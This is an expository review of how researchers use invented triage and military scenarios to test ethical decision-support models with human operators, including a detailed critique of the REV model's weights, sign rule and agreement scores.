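# Using fictional scenarios to evaluate ethical decision-support models with human operators

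## What these studies test and why their scenarios are invented

An ethical decision-support model is a computer model that ranks, recommends or restricts actions on ethical grounds while a person keeps some part in the decision. Such a model might advise a doctor on who gets the last intensive-care bed, or an officer on which strike would do less wrong. Researchers often test these models on invented cases. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one from a Dutch experiment. A pandemic has filled the hospital, and a participant playing the physician on duty has one free intensive-care bed for two patients who both qualify on medical grounds. The screen shows figures on earlier patients and, below them, a recommendation that the physician may ignore. None of the 21 people who played the physician worked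 in or studied medicine.

The operator is the person who uses or oversees the model during the task. In many studies, a layperson or student stands in for a professional, which limits how far the results apply to hospitals or armies. The scenario is the invented situation, with a role, some stated facts and a decision to make. A vignette is a short written scenario that people judge without further interaction, such as the bed problem printed on paper with a request for an answer. In an interactive simulation, earlier decisions change what happens later. In a computer version of the bed problem, for example, a bed given away at ten o'clock is unavailable when someone sicker arrives at eleven.

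A trial is one presentation of a scenario to one participant, ending in a decision. If 21 people each triage 16 patients (decide who gets which care when there is too little for all), the study has 336 trials but only 21 participants. A large number of trials can therefore make a study look bigger than it is.

In the definition, "ethical" covers more than programs that discuss morality. A tool that ranks patients "sickest first" applies a moral principle, even if no one on the ward thinks of it that way, whereas a tool that only predicts survival leaves the moral weighing to the doctor. The decisions are also familiar ones. *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between continuing and withdrawing life-sustaining therapy.

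### What such models may do to their users

In *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, Poszler and Lange (2024) reviewed the literature on how these systems help or hinder their users. They searched three databases for work published up to the end of 2023, screened 1,211 distinct records, followed citations from the relevant ones and ended with 45 publications.

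They sort the systems by how each one guides users. A process-oriented system takes users through their own reasoning without a fixed ethical benchmark. It might list the options, point out that civilians are present, or ask for the reasons behind a choice. An outcome-oriented system pushes users towards a result that follows from principles the user or programmer chose beforehand. Their example is the "sickest first" tool.

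The literature that Poszler and Lange collect describes several hoped-for benefits: users notice moral features they would have missed, see options beyond an either-or choice, catch their own biases and act more in line with their own principles. It also describes three possible harms: moral deskilling, where people lose the ability to make ethical decisions because they stop practising; moral values that stop changing and stay fixed at whatever the system contains; and responsibility gaps, where nobody can properly answer for the outcome. Poszler and Lange propose that all three harms grow as a system moves from guiding the decision process to steering the outcome.

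That is plausible, but it rests mostly on argument. Only five of the 45 publications Poszler and Lange reviewed used any empirical method, and all those up to the end of 2019 were purely conceptual. They left out work on how to build ethical reasoning into machines, so their count probably omits some tests of models working alone. Poszler and Lange call the lack of empirical evidence an important limitation and offer their conclusions as propositions for others to test. The data that do exist can contradict the theory. Several philosophers expected an artificial moral adviser to be at least consistent, but Krügel and colleagues, whom the review cites, found that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice on the same moral issue.

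An afternoon-long study with an invented scenario can show whether advice changes what people decide and what they feel responsible for, but it is too short to show deskilling, which would presumably take months or years to appear.

### Four questions for one scenario

The bed scenario can serve four tests. In the first, a researcher gives both patients' cases to the model, with no operator present, and checks whether its choice agrees with those of human judges. The second test is whether operators decide differently with the model's advice than in a baseline condition, the same task without the model's help. The third is whether the operator keeps control of what happens and responsibility for it. The fourth is whether the operator would let the model decide, which is called delegation. The studies so far give little support for treating a good result on one of these tests as a good result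 on the others.

People who take advice from a model that agrees with experts do not necessarily reach the same answers as the experts. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, laypeople judged how urgently medical complaints needed care. They were more accurate with a well-performing symptom-assessment app than alone, but less accurate than the app itself. Using ChatGPT did not improve their accuracy. The gap between the model's accuracy and that of the people using it was easy to see because the medical questions had known right answers. An ethical task may well have the same gap but no known right answers to measure it against.

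Advice can also change decisions without improving them. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) gave an earlier version of the triage task to seven health professionals. When the recommendation differed from their own first opinion, many of them took this as a sign to change their decision. They assumed it reflected what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had judged the patients without any limit on beds. Counting only changed decisions would have made this advice look successful. Similarly, in the diagnostic study *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or from a colleague. The laypeople in the self-triage study, however, frequently ignored wrong recommendations,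 so researchers can't assume in advance how much people will defer to advice.

Control is harder to measure, because people's reports of it can differ from their behaviour. Van den Bosch and colleagues had the same participants triage alone and then under three ways of sharing the work with a model. Ratings of felt control showed no detectable difference across the four conditions, but the share of decisions that complied with the ethical guidelines did differ and was lowest when people worked alone. With so few participants, the study may have missed a modest effect on felt control, but the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

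Responsibility is also hard to measure. In the preprint *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They worked with an aggressive model in some rounds, a conservative one in others, and none in the rest. The models influenced their decisions in the morally hard trials. According to the published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), explicit responsibility fell when the cadets worked with either model. Their implicit sense of agency, an indirect measure of how much they felt they were the author of an action, rose in the morally challenging situations. These results come from different comparisons and do not strictly contradict each other, but using only one of the measures could have given a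 much simpler picture of how the models affected the cadets.

People may delegate a decision to a model for reasons unrelated to its ethical quality. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and a recipient and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who involved it passed on significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. This looks more like shifting blame than trusting the AI's judgement. The problem is probably smaller when people judge decisions that were never theirs to make. For its In the Moment programme, the US defence research agency DARPA planned to ask triage professionals which of several unlabelled decision-makers, human or machine, they would delegate to (*Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*, 2022).

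### Why researchers invent the cases

Researchers often invent scenarios because they cannot get real records. Militaries keep the files on strikes secret, and a record of who did not get a hospital bed is a private medical document. Inventing a case avoids this problem, but an invented patient has only the details the writer thought to include. Van den Bosch and colleagues gave each of their patients a face, a short medical story and a few social facts. They later suspected that patients described so briefly might not stir the feelings that make people treat age or family as morally relevant, and they suggested using film clips or live actors instead.

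Some events are also so rare that there are no records to base a scenario on. When the Dutch experiment ran in February 2021, the government had a protocol ready for "code black", the point at which hospitals would have to choose between patients on non-medical grounds, but code black never happened. The researchers therefore had to invent the scenario, and had no real outcomes to compare theirs with. They wrote their own rules for how patients recover or die, aimed to make them plausible, and did not claim they were medically valid. When one condition yields more survivors than another, its operators did better under those rules, but this does not show that more real patients would have lived.

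Researchers also invent scenarios because some harms cannot ethically be staged. No ethics committee would let a researcher withhold a bed from a dying patient to see how an adviser performs. For the same reason, the British defence case study *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* uses an invented worst case, in which a commander under time pressure launches a strike on a system's recommendation. The data behind the recommendation are flawed, and civilians die without the strike achieving its aim. The case study examines who is responsible for the deaths. It divides responsibility between the developers and the military organisation but holds the commander ultimately accountable for his or her own actions. The drawback of an invented case is that everyone involved knows nobody will get hurt. Several of the Dutch participants still said they found certain triage decisions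 oppressive, but we cannot tell from this whether they would have made the same choices with a real patient in front of them.

A real case also records only one person's decision. If a doctor gave the bed to the younger patient, the file will not show what twenty other doctors would have done with the same facts. For choices with "no agreed upon right answer", as DARPA puts it, that spread of opinion is the nearest thing to a standard. Researchers can give an invented case to as many people as they can recruit, but they still have to decide whose judgement counts. The Dutch experiment used a single expert, who had more than twenty years' experience as an ambulance nurse and judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were left. An operator who held back the last bed because worse cases were on their way could therefore lose marks for doing so.

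Finally, inventing scenarios lets a researcher change one fact at a time. To learn whether age affected a decision, a researcher wants two patients who differ only in age, and a hospital will hardly ever have them. Vignettes work well for this, but interactive simulations work badly because each decision changes the situation for the next. The Dutch participants all met the same patients in a given condition, but with different beds still free. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that their wish for a natural task conflicted with experimental control. A researcher studying the effect of a single fact should probably accept that a vignette is less natural. But a vignette leaves out most of what matters for studying whether people keep control over a model as events unfold.

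### Validity, and who is compared with whom

Construct validity concerns whether the scenario and its measures capture the ethical quality they are said to capture. The Dutch experiment failed in this respect when it tried to measure moral control, meaning the operator's power to make the joint decisions fit his or her own values. The researchers asked each participant whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who gets a bed, then scored every decision as consistent with those answers (+1), unrelated to them (0) or inconsistent with them (−1). The averages were close to zero in all conditions, which, taken at face value, would suggest that nobody had moral control.

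But the average was also about zero (−0.02) in the baseline condition, where participants made every decision themselves, with no model to take control away. The measure therefore cannot have been tracking what it was named for. This may be partly because participants were supposed to follow the guidelines first and use their own values only where the guidelines gave no answer. The researchers mainly blame the questionnaire, which asked for opinions in the abstract and gave people little reason to think hard about them.

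External validity is whether a finding holds for other people, other cases and real work. Van der Waa and colleagues asked the seven professionals in the earlier study how well the task and its pressures matched what they knew or would expect. The average ratings were about 76 out of 100 on both counts, though two of the professionals thought patients arrived too fast. These ratings give some reassurance that the task is realistic, but they don't make the decisions of 21 laypeople evidence of how physicians decide.

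It also matters whether a study compares the same people across conditions or different people. In a within-subject comparison, every participant goes through every condition, so a cautious person is cautious in all of them and the difference between conditions is easier to detect, even in a small sample. But people also learn, tire and start to guess what the researcher is looking for. Van den Bosch and colleagues always put the baseline first and shuffled only the three assisted conditions, so some of the improvement from working alone to working with the model may be due to practice. The comparisons among the assisted conditions are more reliable. In the study with professionals, everyone followed the same order, so it cannot separate the effect of an arrangement from the effect of its position in that order.

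A between-subject comparison gives each condition to a different group, so nothing carries over from one condition to the next. However, the groups may differ by chance, and the researcher needs random assignment and many more participants. This design suits questions where experiencing one condition would affect how people respond to the other. van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, asked whether keeping a human in the loop is enough to protect triage from biased advice. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), a thesis on the same problem, participants worked with either a biased or an unbiased model. Someone who had just noticed one model favouring one sort of patient would be unlikely to judge a second model as they normally would.

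## Writing dilemmas that set one ethical principle against another

A useful dilemma forces a model to violate one ethical consideration in order to respect another. If one course of action is better on every count, almost any rule will pick it, and the scenario reveals little about the model. Reed, Petty and colleagues (2016), in *A principles-based model of ethical considerations in military decision making*, describe the whole process for a military adviser, from choosing the principles to scoring the answers. Their Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model compares two courses of action and recommends the one that does less ethical wrong. A commander would then weigh that advice against military effectiveness and logistics. No operator used the model in the study, however. Reed and colleagues compared its answers with those of people who had read the same six vignettes without seeing its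 advice.

### From counting harms to weighing principles

The REV model grew out of the Metric of Evil, which a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville developed from a US Army proposal. In *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, Reed and Jones (2013) explain that a user estimates 27 measurable consequences of each course of action, such as the number of non-combatants killed, cultural buildings destroyed and treaties violated, and states whether each is intended or only foreseen. The model then multiplies each consequence by a weight, adds up the results and identifies the lesser evil.

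To find the weights, the developers asked 35 experts, 20 from the Army and 15 academics or religious professionals, to judge historical cases. One question was whether the United States' actions in Afghanistan were more or less evil than the Taliban's. The developers adjusted the weights until the model's judgments matched the experts' as often as possible. The best version put 90% of the weight on non-combatants killed, 7% on non-combatants captured or missing, 3% on enemies captured or missing, and none on the other 24 consequences. The fitted formula took the square root of each count, so 100 deaths weighed only ten times as much as one.

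According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Metric of Evil* page, one version matched the experts' judgments about as well as the human raters did. But a commander would learn little from a model with these weights beyond whether civilians were going to die. Reed and Jones could not say whether the weights reflected a general moral view or just the four cases and 35 people behind them. People also bring loyalties to real cases, and an American officer may find it hard to judge the United States and the Taliban by the same standard. For the REV model, Reed and colleagues replaced the list of consequences with ethical principles and wrote fictional scenarios, partly to reduce this kind of bias.

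### Choosing four principles

Reed and colleagues took their candidates from four sources: the general moral duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed in 1930, a well-known set of four principles for medical ethics, the US Law of Armed Conflict, and just war theory as the Catholic Catechism presents it. They matched up principles that seemed equivalent and then counted. A principle earned one point for appearing in Ross's list, one for the medical list and two for each of the military sources, so the maximum was six. They kept every principle with at least four points:

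- Civilian non-maleficence (six points): avoid harming civilians, especially on purpose.
- Proportionality (five points): do not cause damage far in excess of what the aggressor caused.
- Necessity (four points): act only if the action is militarily necessary and peaceful attempts have failed.
- Prospect of success (four points): do not inflict harm for a lost cause.

The choice to award double points decided the outcome. Necessity and prospect of success each appear in two of the four sources, but so do beneficence (doing good to others), proper authority to order an action, and avoiding harm to combatants. With one point per source, all five would have tied. The two military sources are also not independent, since Reed and colleagues note that just war theory is a main driver of the US law. A principle from that tradition could therefore appear in both and receive four points almost automatically.

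Favouring military sources is reasonable for a military tool, but it left the model with no direct way to count soldiers' deaths, which matters in the border village scenario.

### Six pairs, six scenarios

Reed and colleagues wrote one scenario for each of the six possible pairs of the four principles. Every scenario has two courses of action, each of which violates one principle of the pair. They tried to keep the other two principles out of the story as far as realism allowed. They borrowed the outlines from real events during or after the Second World War.

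| Scenario and historical basis | One course of action, and what it violates | The other course of action, and what it violates |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental warfare (US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945) | End a submarine blockade: civilian non-maleficence | Continue the blockade: necessity |
| The border encroachment (India–Pakistan dispute over Kashmir) | Ground assault: civilian non-maleficence | Air strike: proportionality |
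| Stabilization (US operations in Afghanistan) | Urban sweep: civilian non-maleficence | Continue rural patrols: prospect of success |
| The archipelago (sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982) | Sink an escorting warship: necessity | Sink a transport: proportionality |
| Last-ditch offensive (Battle of the Bulge, 1944–45) | Surrender unconditionally: necessity | Launch a counter-offensive: prospect of success |
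| Merchant ship crew recovery (seizure of the SS *Mayaguez*, 1975) | Military recovery operation: proportionality | Seize a ship and negotiate: prospect of success |

In one such dilemma, "The border encroachment", the participant makes military decisions for a country called Green. After three years of skirmishes over a disputed province, soldiers from neighbouring Purple have seized a village there and are keeping the inhabitants from leaving. Green can retake the village by a ground assault, which would cause about 700 civilian casualties, half Green citizens and half Purple immigrants, and around 65 combatant casualties across both sides. Alternatively, it can bomb the base across the border that supplies the occupiers. The air strike would cause 5,000 combatant casualties, mostly Purple, but no civilian ones, because Purple has already evacuated its civilians.

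In the scenario, either course is certain to drive Purple out of the village, so the two don't differ in their prospect of success. Because of the evacuation, they don't differ in civilian casualties at the base either. The only thing meant to be wrong with the air strike is its scale.

The scenario doesn't completely separate proportionality from the safety of civilians. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and participants are told that Purple will probably see the air strike as a dangerous escalation. A participant might choose the ground assault to avoid a nuclear exchange that would kill far more than 700 civilians. The model would code that answer as putting proportionality above the safety of civilians, even though the participant chose it to protect civilians. The strike would also damage five facilities that supply essential utilities to Purple's population, which arguably harms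 civilians too.

Other labels are also open to question. Reed and colleagues define necessity as a limit on military action, yet they count an unconditional surrender as violating it. Participants never saw the labels, sensibly, since a label could have steered their answers. But the article describes no check that participants recognised the violations the scenario writers had in mind. The researchers could easily have checked by asking participants after each decision what they thought was wrong with each option.

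### Who answered, and how

Reed and colleagues first ran a two-week pilot of the online survey, which received 97 responses. They used it to check that the website worked, that people understood the scenarios and that the task took a reasonable time (typically 10 to 15 minutes). They excluded the pilot answers from the main data. For the main survey, they contacted more than 1,000 people directly, and 141 responded.

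The participants sorted themselves into three groups: 51 military experts, 35 humanities experts and 55 non-experts. The military category included government civilians as well as people with military training or experience, and the humanities category included counsellors and social workers as well as philosophers. Of the participants who gave some background information, 18% reported combat experience, so the "experts" had not necessarily had to choose between courses of action in a war.

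Each participant judged which of two courses of action was ethically preferable in all six scenarios. The five-point scale had "clearly preferable" and "somewhat preferable" for each option, with "neither" in the middle. The software shuffled the order of the scenarios and of the two options. It also named the countries after random colours, excluding red and blue because of their military associations.

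### From weights to a recommendation

The model gives each principle a weight, written w1 to w4, and each course of action a value for how far it violates each principle, written v1 to v4. The total violation of a course of action is a weighted sum:

V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + w3·v3 + w4·v4

Reed and colleagues looked for the weights that gave the best agreement with the 86 experts. They tried all 625 combinations of 0.00, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 for the four weights, then about 100 small random variations on the best one. They ended with 1.00 for civilian non-maleficence, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0.00 for prospect of success.

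Suppose that in the border scenario a violated principle counts as 1 and a respected one as 0. The ground assault totals 1.00 because it violates only civilian non-maleficence, and the air strike totals 0.25 because it violates only proportionality. The model should therefore recommend the air strike, which has the lower total.

The rule printed in the article gives the opposite result. It subtracts the total for course A from the total for course B and recommends A if the answer is below zero. With the ground assault as A, the difference is 0.25 − 1.00 = −0.75, so the rule recommends the ground assault, the worse violation. The most likely explanation is a misprint that reversed either the subtraction or the two recommendations, because Reed and colleagues treat a higher weight as a graver wrong everywhere else. The article gives only overall scores, not the answers to each scenario, so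 readers can't confirm which version the software used. Anyone reusing the formula should reverse the sign.

The participants had also read casualty figures that the REV model does not use. If the ground assault caused seven civilian casualties instead of 700, many people would presumably change their minds, but the model's recommendation would stay the same unless someone also changed the value for the violation. Reed and colleagues included the figures partly because they wanted to compare REV on the same cases with the Metric of Evil, which needed casualty figures as input.

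### What the agreement scores mean

Reed and colleagues scored each rater, whether a person or a model, by comparing its answers with the experts' answers one by one. Two answers agreed if they favoured the same course of action, or if both were "neither". They ignored the difference between "somewhat" and "clearly" preferable, which reduced the five-step scale to three possible answers. The score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. A score of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement half the time and −1 means no agreement.

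The researchers also measured how well experts agreed with each other. They split the 86 experts at random into two halves, used one half as the standard, and compared the other half and all the remaining raters with it. They repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged the results to get the final scores. The last column below converts these scores into shares of agreement.

| Rater | Score | Share of agreement with the experts |
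|---|---|---|
| REV, fitted weights | −0.0650 | 47% |
| Metric of Evil, refitted to this survey | −0.2442 | 38% |
| Military experts | −0.2455 | 38% |
| Non-experts | −0.2589 | 37% |
| Humanities experts | −0.2603 | 37% |
| Random answers | −0.2727 | 36% |
| REV, counting civilian harm only | −0.3783 | 31% |
| REV, equal weights | −0.6438 | 18% |

All the scores are negative, but with three possible answers, two people can easily disagree more than half the time without disagreeing on principle. The low agreement among the experts is more surprising. A military expert matched the rest of the panel 38% of the time, while random answers would have matched it 36% of the time.

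Reed and colleagues report that most of the gaps between neighbouring groups are statistically significant. But they treat 1,000 random splits of the same 86 experts as 1,000 separate samples, so even tiny gaps come out as significant. For example, humanities experts beat random answers by about half a percentage point, which is too small to support any claim about expertise, yet the reported p-value is below 0.001.

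### Why the model beat the experts

Reed and colleagues' main finding is that the REV model agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. They conclude that the model "does a usefully good job of modeling the experts' ethical preferences." Some checks that are not in the article, but can be made from the published scores, suggest a more modest conclusion.

The researchers fitted the weights and scored the model on the same six scenarios. Splitting the experts into halves didn't make the test independent, because the researchers chose the weights that did best across all the splits. The weights probably overfit this panel only slightly, since 86 people answered and the model isn't very flexible. But the study provides no evidence of how the model would perform on new scenarios, which are the only kind a commander would bring.

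The model also had an advantage unrelated to ethics. The equal-weights version scored 18%, probably because it always answered "neither", since two single violations always tie when every weight is the same. If so, about 18% of the experts' answers were "neither". An independent calculation from the random raters' score gives the same figure. The fitted model's answer matched 47% of expert answers, which leaves about 35% for the opposite course of action. If a panel divides 47/35/18, two members picked at random will agree about 38% of the time (0.47² + 0.35² + 0.18²). The experts actually agreed 37% of the time.

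A panel divided in this way would produce almost exactly the experts' low score. Anyone could get the model's higher score by giving the more popular answer each time. The most common answer can never score worse than the average panel member. A six-entry lookup table containing no ethical principles would have matched or beaten the REV model.

The same effect turns up in work on labelling texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of three human coders and found that the models generally agreed more with the majority label than with individual coders. The paper warns that higher agreement need not mean greater accuracy, because a majority vote can override a defensible minority view. That warning applies even more strongly to ethics. If 47% of a panel prefers the air strike and 35% the ground assault, a model that chooses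 the air strike gives the more popular answer, but 35% is too many people to dismiss as mistaken. The developers of the Metric of Evil nevertheless defined accuracy as agreement with the experts, according to the University of Alabama in Huntsville.

The most common answer also depends on who is on the panel. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* reports on a dilemma, adapted from a commander's account, about whether to let civilians fleeing shelling into a military camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused entry. Reed and colleagues pooled 51 military experts with 35 humanities experts and fitted a single set of weights to everyone. Fitting separate weights for each group might have shown whether some of the disagreement was related to profession.

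The result still offers something a lookup table could not, because the REV model has to rank the four principles consistently. If it puts civilian non-maleficence above necessity and necessity above proportionality, it must also put civilian non-maleficence above proportionality. Leaving ties aside, the six pairwise choices among four principles can come out in 64 ways, and only 24 of them fit a consistent ranking. The experts' majority views could have formed a cycle, in which case no set of weights would have fitted them all.

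This suggests a better test, which needs no new data. The researchers could fit the weights without the border scenario and see whether the ranking from the other five predicts how most experts answered it. This would work for the three of the six scenarios whose principles are not next to each other in the ranking. For the other three, the remaining scenarios don't determine which of the two principles ranks higher.

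### What the weights can and cannot show

If the violations are coded as 0 or 1, the fitted weights only rank the principles, because each course of action violates a single principle and the model just compares one weight with another. A weight of 0.65 for necessity therefore doesn't show that it matters about two-thirds as much as civilian non-maleficence. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would give the same six answers. The 625 combinations that the researchers tried produce only 75 different sets of answers, including those with ties.

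The article doesn't list the codes, so 0 and 1 are an inference. They fit the description of the scenarios and would also explain why equal weights did so badly. Under this coding, the weight of 0.00 for prospect of success shows only that the principle ranked last, and a weight of 0.10 or 0.20 would have fitted just as well. Reed and colleagues, however, call the principle relatively irrelevant to the experts and suggest replacing it with another.

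They also conclude that no principle, not even avoiding harm to civilians, completely dominated the others. They base this partly on the version of the model that counted only civilian harm, which scored 31% against the full model's 47%. But both versions give the same answers in the three scenarios where civilian harm is at stake, because it has the largest weight in both. In the other three scenarios, neither course of action counts as harming civilians, so the civilian-only version rates both actions equally and answers "neither", which few experts chose. The 16-percentage-point gap therefore comes entirely from scenarios in which civilian harm could not have dominated the other principles.

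Taken literally, the fitted weights even imply the opposite. The other three add up to 0.90, so the model would choose violating all the other principles at once over harming civilians. But the sum is no more meaningful than the sizes of the individual weights. If the researchers had chosen 0.75 for necessity, the model would have given the same answers to all six scenarios, but the three smaller weights would have added up to exactly 1.00.

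The experts' answers are better evidence for the claim than the model is. If "neither" was about equally common in all the scenarios, roughly 44% of answers in the three civilian scenarios chose the action that spared civilians, and roughly 38% chose the one that harmed them. (If the software used the printed sign rule, these two figures swap places.) Either way, many experts were willing to accept civilian harm for the sake of another goal, at least in a fictional scenario. That supports the view that people do not always put avoiding civilian harm first, although some experts may have been worried about nuclear escalation.

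The refitted Metric of Evil is another reason not to treat weights as a direct measure of what experts care about. On the historical cases, non-combatant deaths had 90% of the weight. On the six REV scenarios, civilian casualties had 51% and friendly utility facilities destroyed had around 40%. The weight on facilities is probably high because the number destroyed happened to separate the popular options from the unpopular ones in these six scenarios. Experts are unlikely to care almost as much about their own side's power stations as about civilian casualties.

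### A dilemma written to compare theories

Reed and colleagues needed a panel of raters because they wanted the model to reproduce human judgements. Researchers can also use a dilemma to compare ethical theories, in which case they may not need raters. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) formalised three theories and applied them to a single case, the drone dilemma.

A military drone has orders to destroy an enemy missile launcher that threatens an important ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians. In this story the drone decides, but Bonnemains and colleagues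 suggest that such a system could present arguments from several ethical theories to an operator who shares control.

Their utilitarian model evaluates a decision by its consequences. The scenario doesn't specify how many civilians are in danger or what the factory is worth, so the model can't compare the outcomes and leaves both decisions undetermined. Once the researchers add the rule that people matter more than goods, blocking the missile becomes acceptable and carrying on becomes unacceptable. The rule ignores quantity, as they acknowledge, so any harm to people would outweigh any loss of goods.

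The deontological model judges the decision itself, whatever follows from it. The researchers class both decisions as good, and the model accordingly accepts both.

The third theory is the Doctrine of Double Effect, which allows a harmful side effect under certain conditions but forbids using harm as a means to a good end. Strangely, it forbids blocking the missile, because the destruction of the drone is the means of saving the civilians. Carrying on passes this test, since harming the civilians doesn't help to save the factory, but the harm must also be proportionate to the benefits. The researchers assume that the harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Carrying on is therefore acceptable if the harm has to be proportionate to only one benefit, but not if it has to be proportionate to each of them.

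Bonnemains and colleagues themselves ask whether we should expect a machine to sacrifice itself when human lives are at risk. Their model reaches its verdict because it counts the loss of a drone as the same general kind of harm as an injury to a person. A panel of raters would probably have rejected that verdict, but their scores alone would not have shown which assumption produced it. The assumption is visible in the formal version, and the researchers also list the other subjective choices they made: which facts to include, which facts count as positive, which decisions are good in themselves and how to combine several comparisons into one.

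The REV model depends on similar choices, but they are harder to see because they are built into the scenario labels. A writer could use both methods, first running a draft dilemma through a few formal theories to find which assumptions change the answer, then using the survey to ask people about those assumptions directly.

### What two options leave out

One rater in Reed and colleagues' study reported "often" being able to think of "much better options" than the two offered. In the border scenario, Green might negotiate for the villagers' release before attacking, or cut the supply route without destroying the whole base. An experienced officer may be especially likely to think of such alternatives, so a two-option dilemma can prevent the most competent participants from using their skill. Reed and colleagues suggest offering more courses of action or letting participants construct their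 own. That would be more realistic but would make answers much harder to compare, since two people might never judge the same option.

The middle of the answer scale is a poor substitute for a missing option. Raters might choose "Neither action is ethically preferable" because they find both actions acceptable, find both forbidden, can't decide or want a third choice. Another rater reported that struggling to balance ethics with personal experience and opinions had pulled the answers towards the centre. The scoring method counts all of these raters as agreeing with each other.

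A forced comparison also can't establish that an action is permissible. Reed and Jones make this point about the Metric of Evil, since one action can be less evil than another and still be wrong. The REV model has the same limit. If both courses of action would be war crimes, it will still recommend one unless their totals tie, and the commander would get no warning to look for another plan.

The details a writer uses to distinguish the options also shape what people think they are deciding about. Bonnemains and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should hit, for describing the potential victims by features such as age and body weight. Visitors have little else to go on, so they choose by those features whether or not they would have thought of them unprompted. Such a survey shows how people trade off the features they are given,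 but not that those features would matter to them in a case they described themselves.

Perhaps the most serious omission is compromise. The field study *Robots in the moral loop* notes that yes-or-no dilemmas leave finer trade-offs unobserved. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave people intermediate options, and many chose a compromise that partly satisfied both conflicting values. Their choices were consistent enough to pass a demanding test of rational choice, so careless answering does not explain them. *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023) describes the dilemma the researchers used, which set the lives of civilians against those of soldiers. People could sacrifice some but not all of the civilians to save more soldiers, though not the greatest possible number.

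The REV model would need a different formula to reproduce that pattern. Suppose Green had a third plan that was half as bad for civilians as the ground assault and half as disproportionate as the air strike. Its total would be 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is better than the ground assault but worse than the air strike. Whatever the weights are, the total for such a plan is halfway between the other two, so the model would never rank it above both. To recommend the compromise, the formula would have to count the second half of a violation as worse than the first half, and scenarios with only two options provide no data for estimating how much worse.

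## Replacing real operational data with invented detail

Reed and colleagues could take the outlines of their six scenarios from public history. A researcher who starts from a classified strike report or a hospital file has a harder job, because most participants may not see the original at all. The researcher has to swap the sensitive facts for invented ones without changing the decision. One reasonable procedure has four steps:

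1. List the facts on which the decision turns. A fact belongs on the list if changing it could change what a sensible person would do.
2. Go through the whole record and mark everything secret, personal or identifying.
3. Replace each marked fact that is on the list with an invented equivalent, and delete the marked facts that the decision doesn't need.
4. Ask practitioners whether the replacement changes the decision.

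An equivalent is a fact that affects the choice in the same way. If a commander had eight minutes to decide, a scenario could allow seven or nine, but an hour would change the decision. The replacements also have to be consistent with each other. If a writer moves a village further from the hospital, the ambulance has to take longer to arrive. The model also has to run on the invented facts, because advice based on the original data would apply to a different case from the one on the operator's screen.

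In the check with practitioners, people who read both versions will probably try to answer consistently, so it is better to give each person one version, assigned at random. But everyone who gets the original needs permission to see it, and few people may have that permission. If 20 officers read each version, and 14 choose to strike in the original but only 10 in the replacement, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers should therefore also ask the officers which facts decided their choice. If those who read the original keep mentioning a fact that the replacement lacks, the list of facts was incomplete, even if both groups made the same choices.

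| Kind of information | What to keep | What to replace | What the scenario loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places and units | Terrain, distances and weather that limit the options | Names, dates and map positions | Local knowledge, such as which road floods |
| Sensor performance | Roughly how reliable a report is, and which errors are likely | Make, range and tested error rates | Operators' experience of how this sensor fails |
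| Rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) | The permissions and prohibitions that affect the choice | Exact wording and thresholds | Practice in interpreting an unclear order |
| Casualty estimates | Who would be harmed, and by which option more | Exact figures and the method behind them | Grounds for doubting the estimate |
| Patient records | Medical need, outlook and any fact under test | Names, dates, rare diagnoses and unusual combinations of facts | The way conditions occur together in real patients, and the real outcome |
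| Faces | Apparent age or distress, if the test concerns them | The photograph, with an actor or a generated face | The knowledge that this person exists |

When invented detail replaces real data, most of the losses make the operator's expertise less useful. An officer who knows that a certain camera mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles might reject bad advice at work but accept the same advice in a scenario with an unnamed camera. A study that replaces such details may therefore underestimate how well professionals catch a model's errors.

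### Why removing names may not be enough

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the standards for classification, and no individual item may reveal it. Officials can classify information about subjects that include military operations and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems.

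Suppose one public document gives a patrol drone's range, another names its base and a third lists its flying hours. A scenario that combined them might show which stretch of coast is unwatched, and when. A reviewer who checked the scenario line by line would miss this, because each detail is already public. Inventing numbers prevents the problem only if readers can't work out the real ones from them. If the writer doubles every distance, for example, anyone who can work out one real distance can recover all the others.

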